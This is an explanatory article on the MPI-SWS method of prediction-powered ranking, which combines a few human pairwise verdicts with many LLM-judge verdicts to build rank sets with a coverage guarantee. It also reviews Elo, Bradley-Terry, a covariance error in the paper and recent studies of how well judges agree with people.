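# Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models: Combining Human and Model Judgments

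## What problem does the method solve?

Prediction-powered ranking is a statistical method for ranking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how often people prefer their answers. Ivi Chatzi, Eleni Straitouri, Suhas Thejaswi and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, published it in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024). The method uses a small set of human judgments to correct a much larger set of judgments by another language model. It gives each ranked model a range of possible positions, such as second to fourth, instead of a single position.

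### Why people compare answers in pairs, and why models took over

Benchmarks, the older tests of language models, mostly ask questions with known right answers. They are cheap to run and repeatable, but they are poorly suited to requests such as planning a holiday or rewriting a letter, which have no single right answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also reported that scores on some standard benchmarks did not distinguish chatbots trained on human feedback from the raw models underneath, although users strongly preferred the trained ones.

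So researchers began asking people directly. In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two models' answers to the same prompt and decides which is better, or calls a tie. One of the best-known sources of such comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes before the site reveals their names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask voters to compare two answers rather than score them because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading scale.

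Votes take time to collect. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, an average of 8,000 per model, and was adding one or two thousand a day. At that pace, a new model would need every vote cast on the site for four to eight days to reach the average.

Researchers without a popular website have to pay for human judgments. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *AlpacaFarm* that 1,000 verdicts by language models cost $6, 50 times less than human annotation, which implies about $300 for 1,000 human verdicts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives higher rough estimates, taken from earlier studies. Per 1,000 items, people cost $1,000 or more and take days, while a model costs $10 to $50 and takes hours. The cost also grows quickly with the number of models, since 12 models form 66 pairs and 50 models form 1,225.

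The cheap alternative is a model judge, a language model that receives the prompt and both answers and makes the pairwise comparison in place of a person. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Dubois and colleagues measured 65% agreement for GPT-4, but the people in their data agreed with each other only 66% of the time. By that standard, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person, at a small fraction of the price.

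Model judges are still widely used, sometimes with only a spot check by people. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese reviewed roughly 100 of the judge's comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.63 and 0.66, and the authors concluded that the judge was a reliable proxy for people.

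A check like this doesn't test the ranking itself. The order stays the same if the judge and people disagree at random and equally often for all models, but if the disagreements are concentrated on one model, that model can move several places. Chatzi and colleagues set out to measure how much uncertainty this mismatch adds to a ranking, which they say practitioners had no way to do.

### Elo, Bradley-Terry and the win rate

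Turning verdicts into a ranking takes a scoring rule. Elo ratings come from chess. When models A and B meet, with ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After the comparison, A's rating changes by K times the gap between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected score, where K is a constant that sets the size of the steps.

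Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. If two models start at 1,400 points with K = 32 and each wins once, the one that won second ends up about three points ahead. This is reasonable in chess, where players get better and worse and recent games are better evidence of their skill, but a fixed version of a language model does not change. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) reshuffled 1,000 simulated results between two models many times. When the models were closely matched, a single ordering gave unstable ratings, which settled only when averaged over 100 or more orderings. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that the order of submissions was one of several factors that could drastically change a language model's Elo score on the programming-contest site Codeforces.

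The Bradley-Terry model (1952) avoids this by fitting all the comparisons at once. It gives each language model m one strength, ξ(m), and the probability that m beats j is 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(j) − ξ(m))). Chiang and colleagues moved Chatbot Arena from Elo to Bradley-Terry because the latter is better suited to statistical estimation.

Both systems give each model a single number, so both assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. But real preferences could be circular. Readers might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity.

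Chatzi and colleagues criticise both Elo and Bradley-Terry for this, citing Boubdir and colleagues among others. *Elo Uncovered*, the paper by Boubdir and colleagues, supports the criticism a little less than the citation suggests. In its simulations, Elo sometimes put two closely matched models in the wrong order, but A always stayed above C, so no cycle appeared. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites stronger evidence from studies that did find preference cycles, though in the verdicts of model judges, not people. In defence of Bradley-Terry, Chiang and colleagues point out that its scores still have valid error bars when the formula is wrong, provided the error bars are computed in a robust way. On their conference poster, Chatzi and colleagues add that Bradley-Terry cannot handle ties, but this is true only of the basic version. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024)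 cites an extension that can.

"Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models" uses the win rate, the probability that a model's answer is preferred to one from another model drawn at random from the ranked group. The win rate does not depend on the order of comparisons or require preferences to be transitive. If model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by equal margins, the three get the same win rate.

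This has a drawback. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, describes plain averaging of wins as naive. Such averages could mislead because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. To prevent that, every model has to meet every other, whereas Bradley-Terry can use common opponents to rank two models that never met. Chatzi and colleagues answer that a model judge can supply the missing comparisons cheaply. But they concede that for a large group, reliable win rates still require a number of human comparisons that grows with the square of the group's size.

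### The human win rate and the judge's win rate

Suppose there are k models. For any two of them, m and j, let p(m, j) be the probability that a person prefers m's answer to j's on a prompt drawn at random. Half the time m's answer appears first and half the time it appears second, and p(m, j) is the average of the two cases. The human win rate of m is then the average over its k − 1 possible opponents:

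θ(m) = (sum of p(m, j) over every other model j) / (k − 1)

The order of the answers is random because position affects verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Averaging over both orders prevents any one model from gaining an advantage from its position.

A tie counts as a win for neither model, so p(m, j) and p(j, m) add up to less than 1 whenever ties occur, and the average win rate in the group falls below one half. A model that wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30% therefore has a θ of 0.30, while a model that wins half and loses half has a θ of 0.50, even though each wins as often as it loses. If a tie counted as half a win, both would have a θ of 0.50.

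θ also depends on the company a model keeps, since adding or removing a rival can change everyone's average. Dubois and colleagues use the term "win rate" for something else, the share of wins against one fixed reference model.

The judge's win rate is defined the same way, with the judge's verdicts in place of people's. Chatzi and colleagues give it its own symbol because it is a different quantity, and they note that several earlier studies had found judge-made rankings at odds with human ones. Suppose people prefer B's answers 40% of the time and the judge prefers them 50% of the time. A thousand judge comparisons will give a rough estimate of 50%, and a million will give a very precise one. More data from the judge reduces the error from a small sample, but it doesn't correct the 10-point difference between the judge's preferences and people's.

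### What a rank set is

Given the human win rates, two numbers describe the position of model m:

l(m) = 1 + the number of models with a higher θ

u(m) = k − the number of models with a lower θ

The true rank set of model m runs from its best position, l(m), to its worst, u(m). Usually no two win rates are exactly equal, so l(m) equals u(m) and the set contains one position.

A model's range of possible ranks, from l to u, widens when other models have the same win rate. If models A, B and C have win rates of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35, B has one model above it and one below, so l(B) = 1 + 1 = 2 and u(B) = 3 − 1 = 2. If B and C instead both have a win rate of 0.375, each has one model above it and none below, so l = 1 + 1 = 2 and u = 3 − 0 = 3 for both.

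| Model | θ, all different | True rank set | θ, B and C equal | True rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 2 | 0.375 | 2 to 3 |
| C | 0.35 | 3 | 0.375 | 2 to 3 |

If all three win rates were equal, each model would have the rank set 1 to 3. A tie between win rates is different from a tie verdict in a single comparison. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank with a single formula, similar to the one for l(m), so two models that share the top score both rank first.

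Nobody knows θ exactly, so rank sets have to be estimated from data and be wide enough to reflect the remaining uncertainty. If the data cannot separate two models, each model's rank set must include the positions it would have in either order. The MPI-SWS method aims for a chosen coverage, say 95%, which is the probability that the rank sets of all the models contain their true positions at once. This guarantee holds in the limit as the human sample grows. Chatbot Arena already published ranks that allowed for sampling error in its human votes, but an allowance for the judge model's errors was still missing.

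### Where the correction comes from

The method uses a tool from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The tool is meant for a scientist who has a few expensive measurements and a machine-learning system that can easily predict the same thing, such as the shapes of proteins. The scientist could treat the predictions as measurements, which is quick but may be wrong, or ignore them, which is safe but leaves very little data.

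Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of predictions with a smaller set of cases that have both a prediction and a measurement. It uses the average prediction error on the smaller set to correct the estimate from the large one, and its confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both steps. The method needs no assumption about how good the predictions are, although bad ones make the interval wider. Its authors trace its simplest form to the older "difference estimator" of survey sampling. For ranking, the model judge makes the predictions, and the human comparisons are the measurements.

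If the predictor is poor, the interval can be wider than one computed from the measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023), a follow-up by Anastasios Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, addresses this with a tuning weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

Chatzi and colleagues credit Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, and separately Pierre Boyeau and colleagues, with using this tool to build single rankings of language models. Chatzi and colleagues claim novelty for their rank sets and the coverage guarantee that comes with them.

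### From preprint to conference paper

The paper changed a good deal during 2024. The first version, a preprint by Chatzi and colleagues dated 27 February, contained the algorithms and the proof but no data. Every comparison had to have a winner, there was no tuning weight, and the authors listed a test on real comparisons as future work. The workshop version, for a meeting in Honolulu on 12 May, was the same in all these respects.

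The final version, which the authors presented as a poster at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 11 December, adds ties, the tuning weight and experiments with real human votes and three model judges. The NeurIPS abstract also adds the word "asymptotically" to the claim that the rank sets cover the true ranking. The preprint's theorem already concerned coverage as the human sample grows, but its abstract did not make this clear.

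## How does the method turn comparisons into rank sets?

The method starts from two sets of pairwise comparisons. The large set contains N comparisons with verdicts from the model judge alone. The shared set is much smaller and contains n comparisons with verdicts from both the judge and a person. In their main experiment, Chatzi and colleagues ranked 12 models using an N of 5,346 and an n of 990.

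The method uses the shared set to correct the judge's win rates from the large set, and estimates the uncertainty of the corrected rates. It then checks, for every pair of models, whether the data are enough to tell which one is better, and builds the rank sets from the results. The computation runs on an ordinary laptop.

### The corrected win rate

For each model m, the method calculates three averages:

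- J_N(m), the share of m's comparisons in the large set that m won according to the judge
- J_n(m), the share of m's comparisons in the shared set that m won according to the judge
- H_n(m), the share of m's comparisons in the shared set that m won according to people

The estimate of the human win rate is then

θ̂(m) = λ J_N(m) − (λ J_n(m) − H_n(m))

where λ is the tuning weight, a number from 0 to 1. If λ is 1, the bracket is the judge's average error on the shared set, and the formula subtracts that error from the judge's win rate in the large set. If λ is 0, the judge drops out and only the human average is left.

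Suppose three models, A, B and C, have the following win rates, and λ is 1.

| Model | Judge, large set | Judge, shared set | People, shared set | Judge's error | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | +0.08 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | +0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge overrates A and C and underrates B. The correction moves B from last place to second.

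The same formula can also be written as

θ̂(m) = H_n(m) + λ (J_N(m) − J_n(m))

In this form, the estimate starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust for chance in the small shared set. The judge gave A a 60% win rate in that set but 62% in the large one, so the shared prompts were probably slightly unfavorable to A, and the formula adds two percentage points to A's human win rate.

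This is also why the judge's biases don't skew the estimate. If the judge favours A, it favours A in both sets, and the bias cancels when the formula subtracts one average from the other. The estimate is therefore right on average for any λ, provided the two sets come from the same distribution, as *PPI++* notes for the general case.

The averages must also give every opponent equal weight, because the win rate does. The raw data from Chatbot Arena had 712 comparisons for one pair of models and 96 for another, so Chatzi and colleagues drew the same number for each of the 66 pairs, with 81 in the large set and 15 in the shared set.

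### Choosing λ

For a single model, the value of λ that gives the most precise estimate is

λ = Cov(H, J) / ((1 + n/N) Var(J))

Here H and J are the human and judge verdicts on one comparison, equal to 1 if the model won and 0 otherwise. Var(J) measures how much the judge's verdicts vary, and Cov(H, J) measures how much they vary together with the human verdicts. Chatzi and colleagues use one λ for all the models, so they sum the covariances and the variances across models before dividing.

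λ would be about 0 for a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to people's, and N / (N + n), or 0.84 in the paper's main experiment, for a judge that always agreed with them. At that higher value, the formula pools all the comparisons and counts each one equally.

The effect on precision is simplest when the large set is big enough that its sampling error is negligible and the judge's verdicts vary as much as people's. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the variance of the corrected win rate is the human-only variance multiplied by 2(1 − ρ) when λ is 1, and by 1 − ρ² when λ takes its best value.

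| Correlation between judge and people | Relative variance, λ = 1 | Relative variance, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

With λ fixed at 1, a useless judge doubles the variance, and a judge helps only if its correlation with people is above one half. The rank sets remain valid in either case, because they widen as the variance grows. With the best λ, rank sets that use a useless judge are about as wide as those from the human comparisons alone.

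*PPI++* tested this by simulation, using 10,000 predictions with three levels of noise. The tuned estimate behaved like the one with λ = 1 when noise was low, and like the one that ignores the predictions when noise was high. At the middle level, it clearly outperformed both. The method estimates λ from the same data as the win rates, but *PPI++* proves that this makes no difference in large samples.

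The judge's usefulness depends on its correlation with human preferences, not its bias. A judge that overrates a model by eight points can still be useful if it accurately predicts which of the model's answers people will like.

A single λ minimises the sum of the variances over all the models, so it may not be the best value for each one. If the judge predicts people's verdicts well for 11 models and badly for the twelfth, the estimate for the twelfth can be less precise than one based on the human comparisons alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate weight for each pair of models.

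### From win rates to rank sets

The corrected win rates still contain sampling error from both sets of comparisons. The method summarises this error in a covariance matrix, Σ̂, which has one row and one column per model. The diagonal holds the variance of each model's estimate, and the other entries show how much the errors of two models move together. These errors often move in opposite directions, because a chance win for one model is a loss for its opponent.

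Averages over many comparisons have errors that roughly follow a normal distribution, so the method can draw a confidence ellipsoid around the estimates. Each point x in this region is a list of possible win rates, one per model, that satisfies

(x − θ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − θ̂) ≤ χ²

The constant χ² is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are models. For three models and 95% confidence, it is 7.815. With three models, the region is shaped like a rugby ball in a three-dimensional space whose axes are the models' win rates.

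Next comes a test for every pair of models. All the points where models m and j have equal win rates form a flat surface, called a hyperplane. If the ellipsoid does not touch it, then every point in the ellipsoid puts the same model ahead, and the method treats the pair as separated. Chatzi and colleagues compute the distance between the ellipsoid and the hyperplane, which is positive exactly when

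|θ̂(m) − θ̂(j)| > √χ² × SE(m, j)

SE(m, j) is the standard error of the difference between the two win rates. Its square is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance.

Suppose each difference in the example has a standard error of 0.02. The threshold is then √7.815 × 0.02, or about 0.056. A leads B by 0.14 and C by 0.17, so the test separates A from both. B's lead of 0.03 over C is too small for the test to separate them.

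The method computes the estimated rank sets with the same formulas as the true ones, but counts one model as above or below another only if the test separated the two. A has two models below it, so its rank set runs from 1 to 3 − 2 = 1. B and C each have one model above and none below, so both have a rank set of 2 to 3.

| Model | Combined rank set | Judge-only rank set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
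| B | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 to 3 | 2 |

The judge-only sets come from the same test without the correction. The judge has far more comparisons, so suppose the standard error of each difference is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.028. The judge puts C ahead of B by 0.08, nearly three times the threshold, so the test gives C only rank 2 and B only rank 3, even though people slightly preferred B in the shared set. To separate B and C, the combined method would need about three and a half times as many human and judge comparisons, assuming its estimate of the gap stayed at 0.03.

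The February 2024 preprint by Chatzi and colleagues mistakenly divided by χ² under the square root in this test instead of multiplying. In the example, that error would have cut the threshold from 0.056 to 0.007 and separated B from C. The NeurIPS version has the correct formula.

### Why the rank sets cover the truth

Theorem 4.1 in the paper is the coverage guarantee. Let l(m) and u(m) be the best and worst positions in model m's true rank set, and l̂(m) and û(m) the estimated ones. If 1 − α is the chosen coverage, such as 95%, then as the number of human comparisons grows,

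lim P( [l(m), u(m)] ⊆ [l̂(m), û(m)] for every model m ) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the ellipsoid contains the true win rates.
2. Take any pair that the test separated, with m above j. Every point in the ellipsoid has a higher win rate for m than for j. The true win rates are one of those points, so m really is better than j. The test has therefore put no pair in the wrong order.
3. Every model that the test placed above m really is above m, so l̂(m) cannot be larger than l(m). Every model that it placed below m really is below m, so û(m) cannot be smaller than u(m). The estimated rank set therefore contains the true one, and this holds for all the models at once.
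4. The probability that the ellipsoid contains the true win rates approaches 1 − α, so the coverage is at least that high in the limit.

The theorem includes the words "at least" because the ellipsoid can miss the true win rates without putting any pair in the wrong order. The published proof starts from a wrong rank set and concludes that the ellipsoid misses the true win rates. It doesn't cover the case where two win rates are exactly equal, but this is easy to fix.

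The proof holds regardless of how good the judge is, but only if the ellipsoid is the right size, which depends on a correct estimate of the covariance.

### What the ellipsoid costs

Testing 66 pairs gives 66 chances of a false separation, so any method has to be stricter than it would be for a single pair. Chatzi and colleagues note that earlier methods for rank sets estimated each item separately and then needed a correction for multiple comparisons. The ellipsoid needs no separate correction because the multiplier √χ² already includes a generous allowance for them.

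The ellipsoid gives valid limits for every weighted combination of the win rates at once, such as the difference between the average of three models and the average of four others. Rank sets need only the differences between pairs of win rates. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error probability equally among the tests, would handle those directly, and the proof of Theorem 4.1 would also work with it. *PPI++* describes a similar alternative to the ellipsoid, a box that divides the error probability among the individual estimates.

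| Models | Pairs | Ellipsoid multiplier, 95% | Bonferroni multiplier, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.80 | 2.39 |
| 12 | 66 | 4.59 | 3.37 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 8.22 | 4.10 |

For 12 models, the ellipsoid requires a gap 36% larger than Bonferroni does before it separates a pair. Making up for that would take about 1.85 times as many comparisons. For 50 models, the required gap is twice Bonferroni's, which means four times as many comparisons. The ellipsoid seems an odd choice for a method meant to save on human comparisons.

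### A scaling error in the printed covariance

The ellipsoid is too cautious if the covariance is right. But the covariance formula printed in the paper, equation 7, makes the variances too small whenever there are more than two models. The formula is

Σ̂ = AAᵀ / N² + BBᵀ / n²

The matrix A has a row for each model and a column for each comparison in the large set. An entry is 0 if the model did not take part in the comparison. Otherwise, it is λ times the judge's verdict, minus the model's average of that quantity. B is the equivalent matrix for the judge's errors in the shared set.

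Take one model, m, and let N_m be the number of comparisons in the large set that include it. Let s² be the average of its squared entries in those comparisons. The diagonal entry of AAᵀ for m is then N_m s², and the printed formula gives a variance of

N_m s² / N²

But m's win rate is an average over N_m comparisons, not N, and the variance of an average is the variance of one observation divided by the number of observations:

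s² / N_m

The second expression is (N / N_m)² times the first. In a balanced design, N comparisons have 2N places to fill, and k models share them equally, so N_m = 2N/k. The ratio is therefore

(N / N_m)² = (k/2)²

With two models, every comparison includes both, the ratio is 1 and the printed formula is correct. With 12 models the ratio is 36. The same factor applies to the shared set and to the covariances between models. (Fixing the number of comparisons for each pair makes the true variance slightly smaller than s² / N_m, but by far too little to matter next to a factor of 36.)

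The general theory in *PPI++* is consistent with this. Its covariance has an extra matrix, the inverse Hessian, on both sides. For win rates in a balanced design, the Hessian is diagonal, and each entry is 2/k, the share of comparisons that include a given model. Its inverse contributes a factor of k/2 on each side, which gives the missing (k/2)². The ppi_py package, which accompanies *PPI++*, also multiplies by the inverse Hessian on both sides when it computes confidence intervals for regressions.

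For 12 models, the printed standard errors are six times too small, so the multiplier of 4.59 amounts to only 0.76 true standard errors. A test with that threshold would separate two equally good models about 44% of the time. In the paper's design, 990 human comparisons give each model 165. For models that win about 40% of the time, a correct human-only ellipsoid separates a pair only when their win rates differ by at least about 25 percentage points, while the printed formula would require only about 4.

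The missing factor does not affect the corrected win rates, which don't use the covariance, or λ in a balanced design, where the factor cancels out. The proof of Theorem 4.1 also holds once the covariance is correct. The NeurIPS proceedings and the February preprint both print the formula with N² and n², and the paper's algorithm for judge-only and human-only rank sets has the same divisor. This check covers only the printed formula and does not establish which variance was used for the experimental results.

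## Can model judges rank models without people?

Chatzi and colleagues argue that rankings made by model judges alone are unreliable. Collecting more judgments from a model does not correct its bias, so a ranking based only on those judgments can be very precise and still wrong.

With judge data alone, the confidence ellipsoid is centred on the judge's win rates, and four times as many comparisons halve its width. With enough data, the test separates every pair of models that the judge rates differently, and each rank set the user sees shrinks to a single position, whether or not the judge's order matches people's. If the orders match, all the sets are correct, but if the judge reverses even one pair, coverage falls towards zero as the data grow, whatever confidence level the user asked for.

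Chatzi and colleagues set a stricter condition than necessary for trusting a model judge. They write that conclusions about human win rates are valid only if the judge's verdicts closely match people's, in distribution, for every prompt and pair of answers. But a ranking can be right even if the win rates are off, as long as their order is correct, and errors on individual answers can cancel out in the average. We can conclude from their argument that a judge-only ranking could be wrong, but we need data to know how often it is.

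### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Chatzi and colleagues started from 33,481 votes that 13,383 people had cast on 20 models. They removed toxic prompts and conversations of more than one turn, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to judge the same pairs of answers by replying with a single letter, A, B or C (for a tie). They dropped the cases where a judge wrote more than the letter, and kept 12 models with at least 96 comparisons for every pair. This left 14,947 instances, each with one prompt, two models' answers, one human verdict and three judge verdicts.

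Nobody knows the true human ranking of these models, so the experiment used a substitute, the baseline, which comes from a larger number of human verdicts. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the authors drew 6,336 instances at random, 96 per pair of models, and built rank sets in four ways. The main test used these amounts of data:

| Rank sets | Human verdicts | Judge verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,336 | 0 |
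| Judge-only | 0 | 6,336 |
| Human-only | 990 | 0 |
| Combined | 990 | 6,336 |

Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models also reports the position that each model's rank sets included most often. At a 95% confidence level, this position differed from the baseline's for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, when GPT-4 was used alone, and for 3 with the combined method. The counts were the same for the other two judges. GPT-4's judge-only sets were wrong more often than the combined ones, even though they were narrower and so implied more certainty.

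Misplacing seven of 12 models may be a smaller error than it sounds. Two swaps between neighbours and one group of three adjacent models all out of place could produce that count while reversing only 4 of the 66 pairs. We can't tell from the count whether GPT-4's ranking was nearly right or badly wrong, although an error in the top two matters to anyone choosing the best model. First place can also depend on very few votes in human rankings. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the human votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

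The paper's main metric is the baseline intersection probability, the share of repetitions in which every model's rank set overlapped its baseline rank set. Judge-only sets scored much lower than the others, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Combined sets made with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus offered a better trade-off between overlap and width than human-only sets, but the authors don't report this advantage for GPT-3.5. Results improved quickly at first, then more slowly, as the number of human verdicts rose from 66 to 2,970.

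### Problems with the metrics

Wider rank sets tend to overlap more. If every model had the rank set 1 to 12, the overlap would be perfect but the ranking would be useless, so the paper also reports the width of the sets.

Overlap is also a weaker test than the paper suggests. Chatzi and colleagues write that it measures how often at least one complete ranking fits both methods' sets. This isn't always so. Suppose the first method puts A ahead of B and the second puts B ahead of A, and neither can place C:

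| Model | First method | Second method | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

All three pairs of sets overlap, so this counts as a success under the metric. But the two methods contradict each other, and no ranking can put both A and B second.

The paper's appendix has a stricter metric, the probability that a method's rank sets fully contain the baseline's. This was very low for every method, and zero or close to it for judge-only sets. A rank set can fail this test and still include the model's true position. For example, a set of 4 to 6 doesn't contain a baseline set of 3 to 6, even if the true position is 5. The bigger problem is that human-only and combined sets were hard to tell apart on this metric, which the authors say is why they turned to overlap. The appendix also reports no significant difference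 in uncertainty between the two. Yet the authors' conference poster describes the combined sets as smaller and more accurate than the human-only ones.

The baseline also shares data with two of the methods it evaluates. Its 6,336 human verdicts include the 990 that the human-only and combined methods use. This overlap reduces the variance of the gap between the human-only win rates and the baseline by 27%, compared with a baseline of the same size built from new verdicts. That is too little to explain a difference of orders of magnitude. But with 2,970 shared verdicts the reduction is 64%, so part of the improvement from adding human verdicts comes from the overlap itself.

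The 1,000 repetitions are not independent, because they all draw on the same 14,947 instances. The rarest pair of models had exactly 96 instances, so every repetition uses the same 96 votes for that pair. If the paper's code uses the covariance formula printed in the paper, all the rank sets are too narrow, including the baseline's.

The judge-only rankings still did badly on every measure. The evidence that a judge improves on 990 human verdicts is much weaker.

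### The synthetic test

Chatzi and colleagues also ran a simulation with a known true ranking. They gave eight models different random win rates and created three artificial judges by adding random errors to those rates and rescaling them. Each of the 300 repetitions used 50,000 comparisons, and the target coverage was 90%.

| Largest error, before rescaling | Judge-only coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.38 |
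| 10 percentage points | 0.13 |
| 30 percentage points | 0.0 |

With 50,000 comparisons, each model appears in 12,500, and the sampling error in a judge's win rate is less than half a percentage point. Judge-only sets are therefore very narrow, and they usually exclude the true ranks when the judge puts two neighbouring models in the wrong order. The exact figures depend on the chosen error sizes. The coverage of the combined sets rose with the number of human verdicts and was higher for more accurate judges.

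The simulation favors the combined method because it uses the same random number x, between 0 and 1, for both the person and the judge in each comparison. The person prefers the first answer if x is below twice the model's win rate with people, and the judge prefers it if x is below twice the model's win rate with the judge. If those rates are 0.25 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6, so the person and the judge disagree only when x falls between them. They agree 90% of the time, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.82, compared with zero if the random draws were separate.

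The shared draw therefore probably makes the judges look more helpful to the combined method than real judges would be. It doesn't affect the judge-only results, which use no human verdicts.

Each simulated comparison also effectively tests only one model, because the second answer can never win and the first answer's chance of winning doesn't depend on its opponent. This removes the link between different models' errors that the method's covariance matrix is supposed to capture.

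### How well do newer judges agree with people?

The case for model judges began in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated this kind of test on the same benchmark, MT-Bench, with 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. Their agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored 85%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 83%.

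Judges have barely improved at predicting preferences on MT-Bench, perhaps because people agree with each other only about as often as judges agree with them. Judges have become much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better, Cohen's kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also found that 27 of 54 judges reached human-level agreement when scoring answers against known correct ones.

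Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that probably explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

Model judges can produce a good ranking even when they often disagree with people on single comparisons. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) tested eight open-weight judges on 55 models from Chatbot Arena. The judges' agreement with human voters on single comparisons, measured by kappa, was only 0.15 to 0.23. But the Spearman correlation between their rankings and the human one was between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 means the order is identical. Each model appeared in roughly 900 comparisons,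 enough for many individual disagreements to average out.

The judges were worse at measuring how far apart the models were. The Elo ratings based on their judgments were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. The judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low, which widens the gaps between strong and weak models without changing their order.

Kargi and Salinas also give an example in which switching judges changed the ranking. On the automated benchmark Arena-Hard, one judge gave Gemini-2.5 a win rate of 79.0%, plus or minus 2 points, while another gave it 49.1%, plus or minus 2.5, which moved it from second place to eighth. Each error bar was small because it covered only the sampling error for one judge.

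Han and Kim (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five model judges compared the answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025, which covered nine models. The table shows how often each judge's final ranking ordered a pair of models differently from the human ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in a different order.

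| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's τ | Pairs in a different order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8 before the study but got 0.67. The judges did worse than in Kargi and Salinas's study, probably because nine popular models are closer in quality than 55 models of all kinds. Some of the disagreement also comes from noise in the human ranking, since only 23 of the 33 pairs with data had a statistically significant winner. GPT-6 Luna may have done poorly because its reasoning was turned off.

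Two cheap models matched people's preferences more closely than the larger Claude models did, so a better model is not necessarily a better judge of what people like. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they didn't test this.

Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts a judge needs to reproduce the human preference between two models reliably. They used 23 pairs with a clear human preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs. This favours judges, because a well-aligned judge can be less noisy than individual voters. But Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16 at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. For those pairs, the judge either preferred the other model or was too evenly split. Chatzi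 and colleagues describe the same problem in much older judges.

Some of the errors favoured particular companies. Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges ranked it fourth. Both judges favoured Anthropic's models more than the voters did, although the Haiku judge, also from Anthropic, favoured them less than the voters did.

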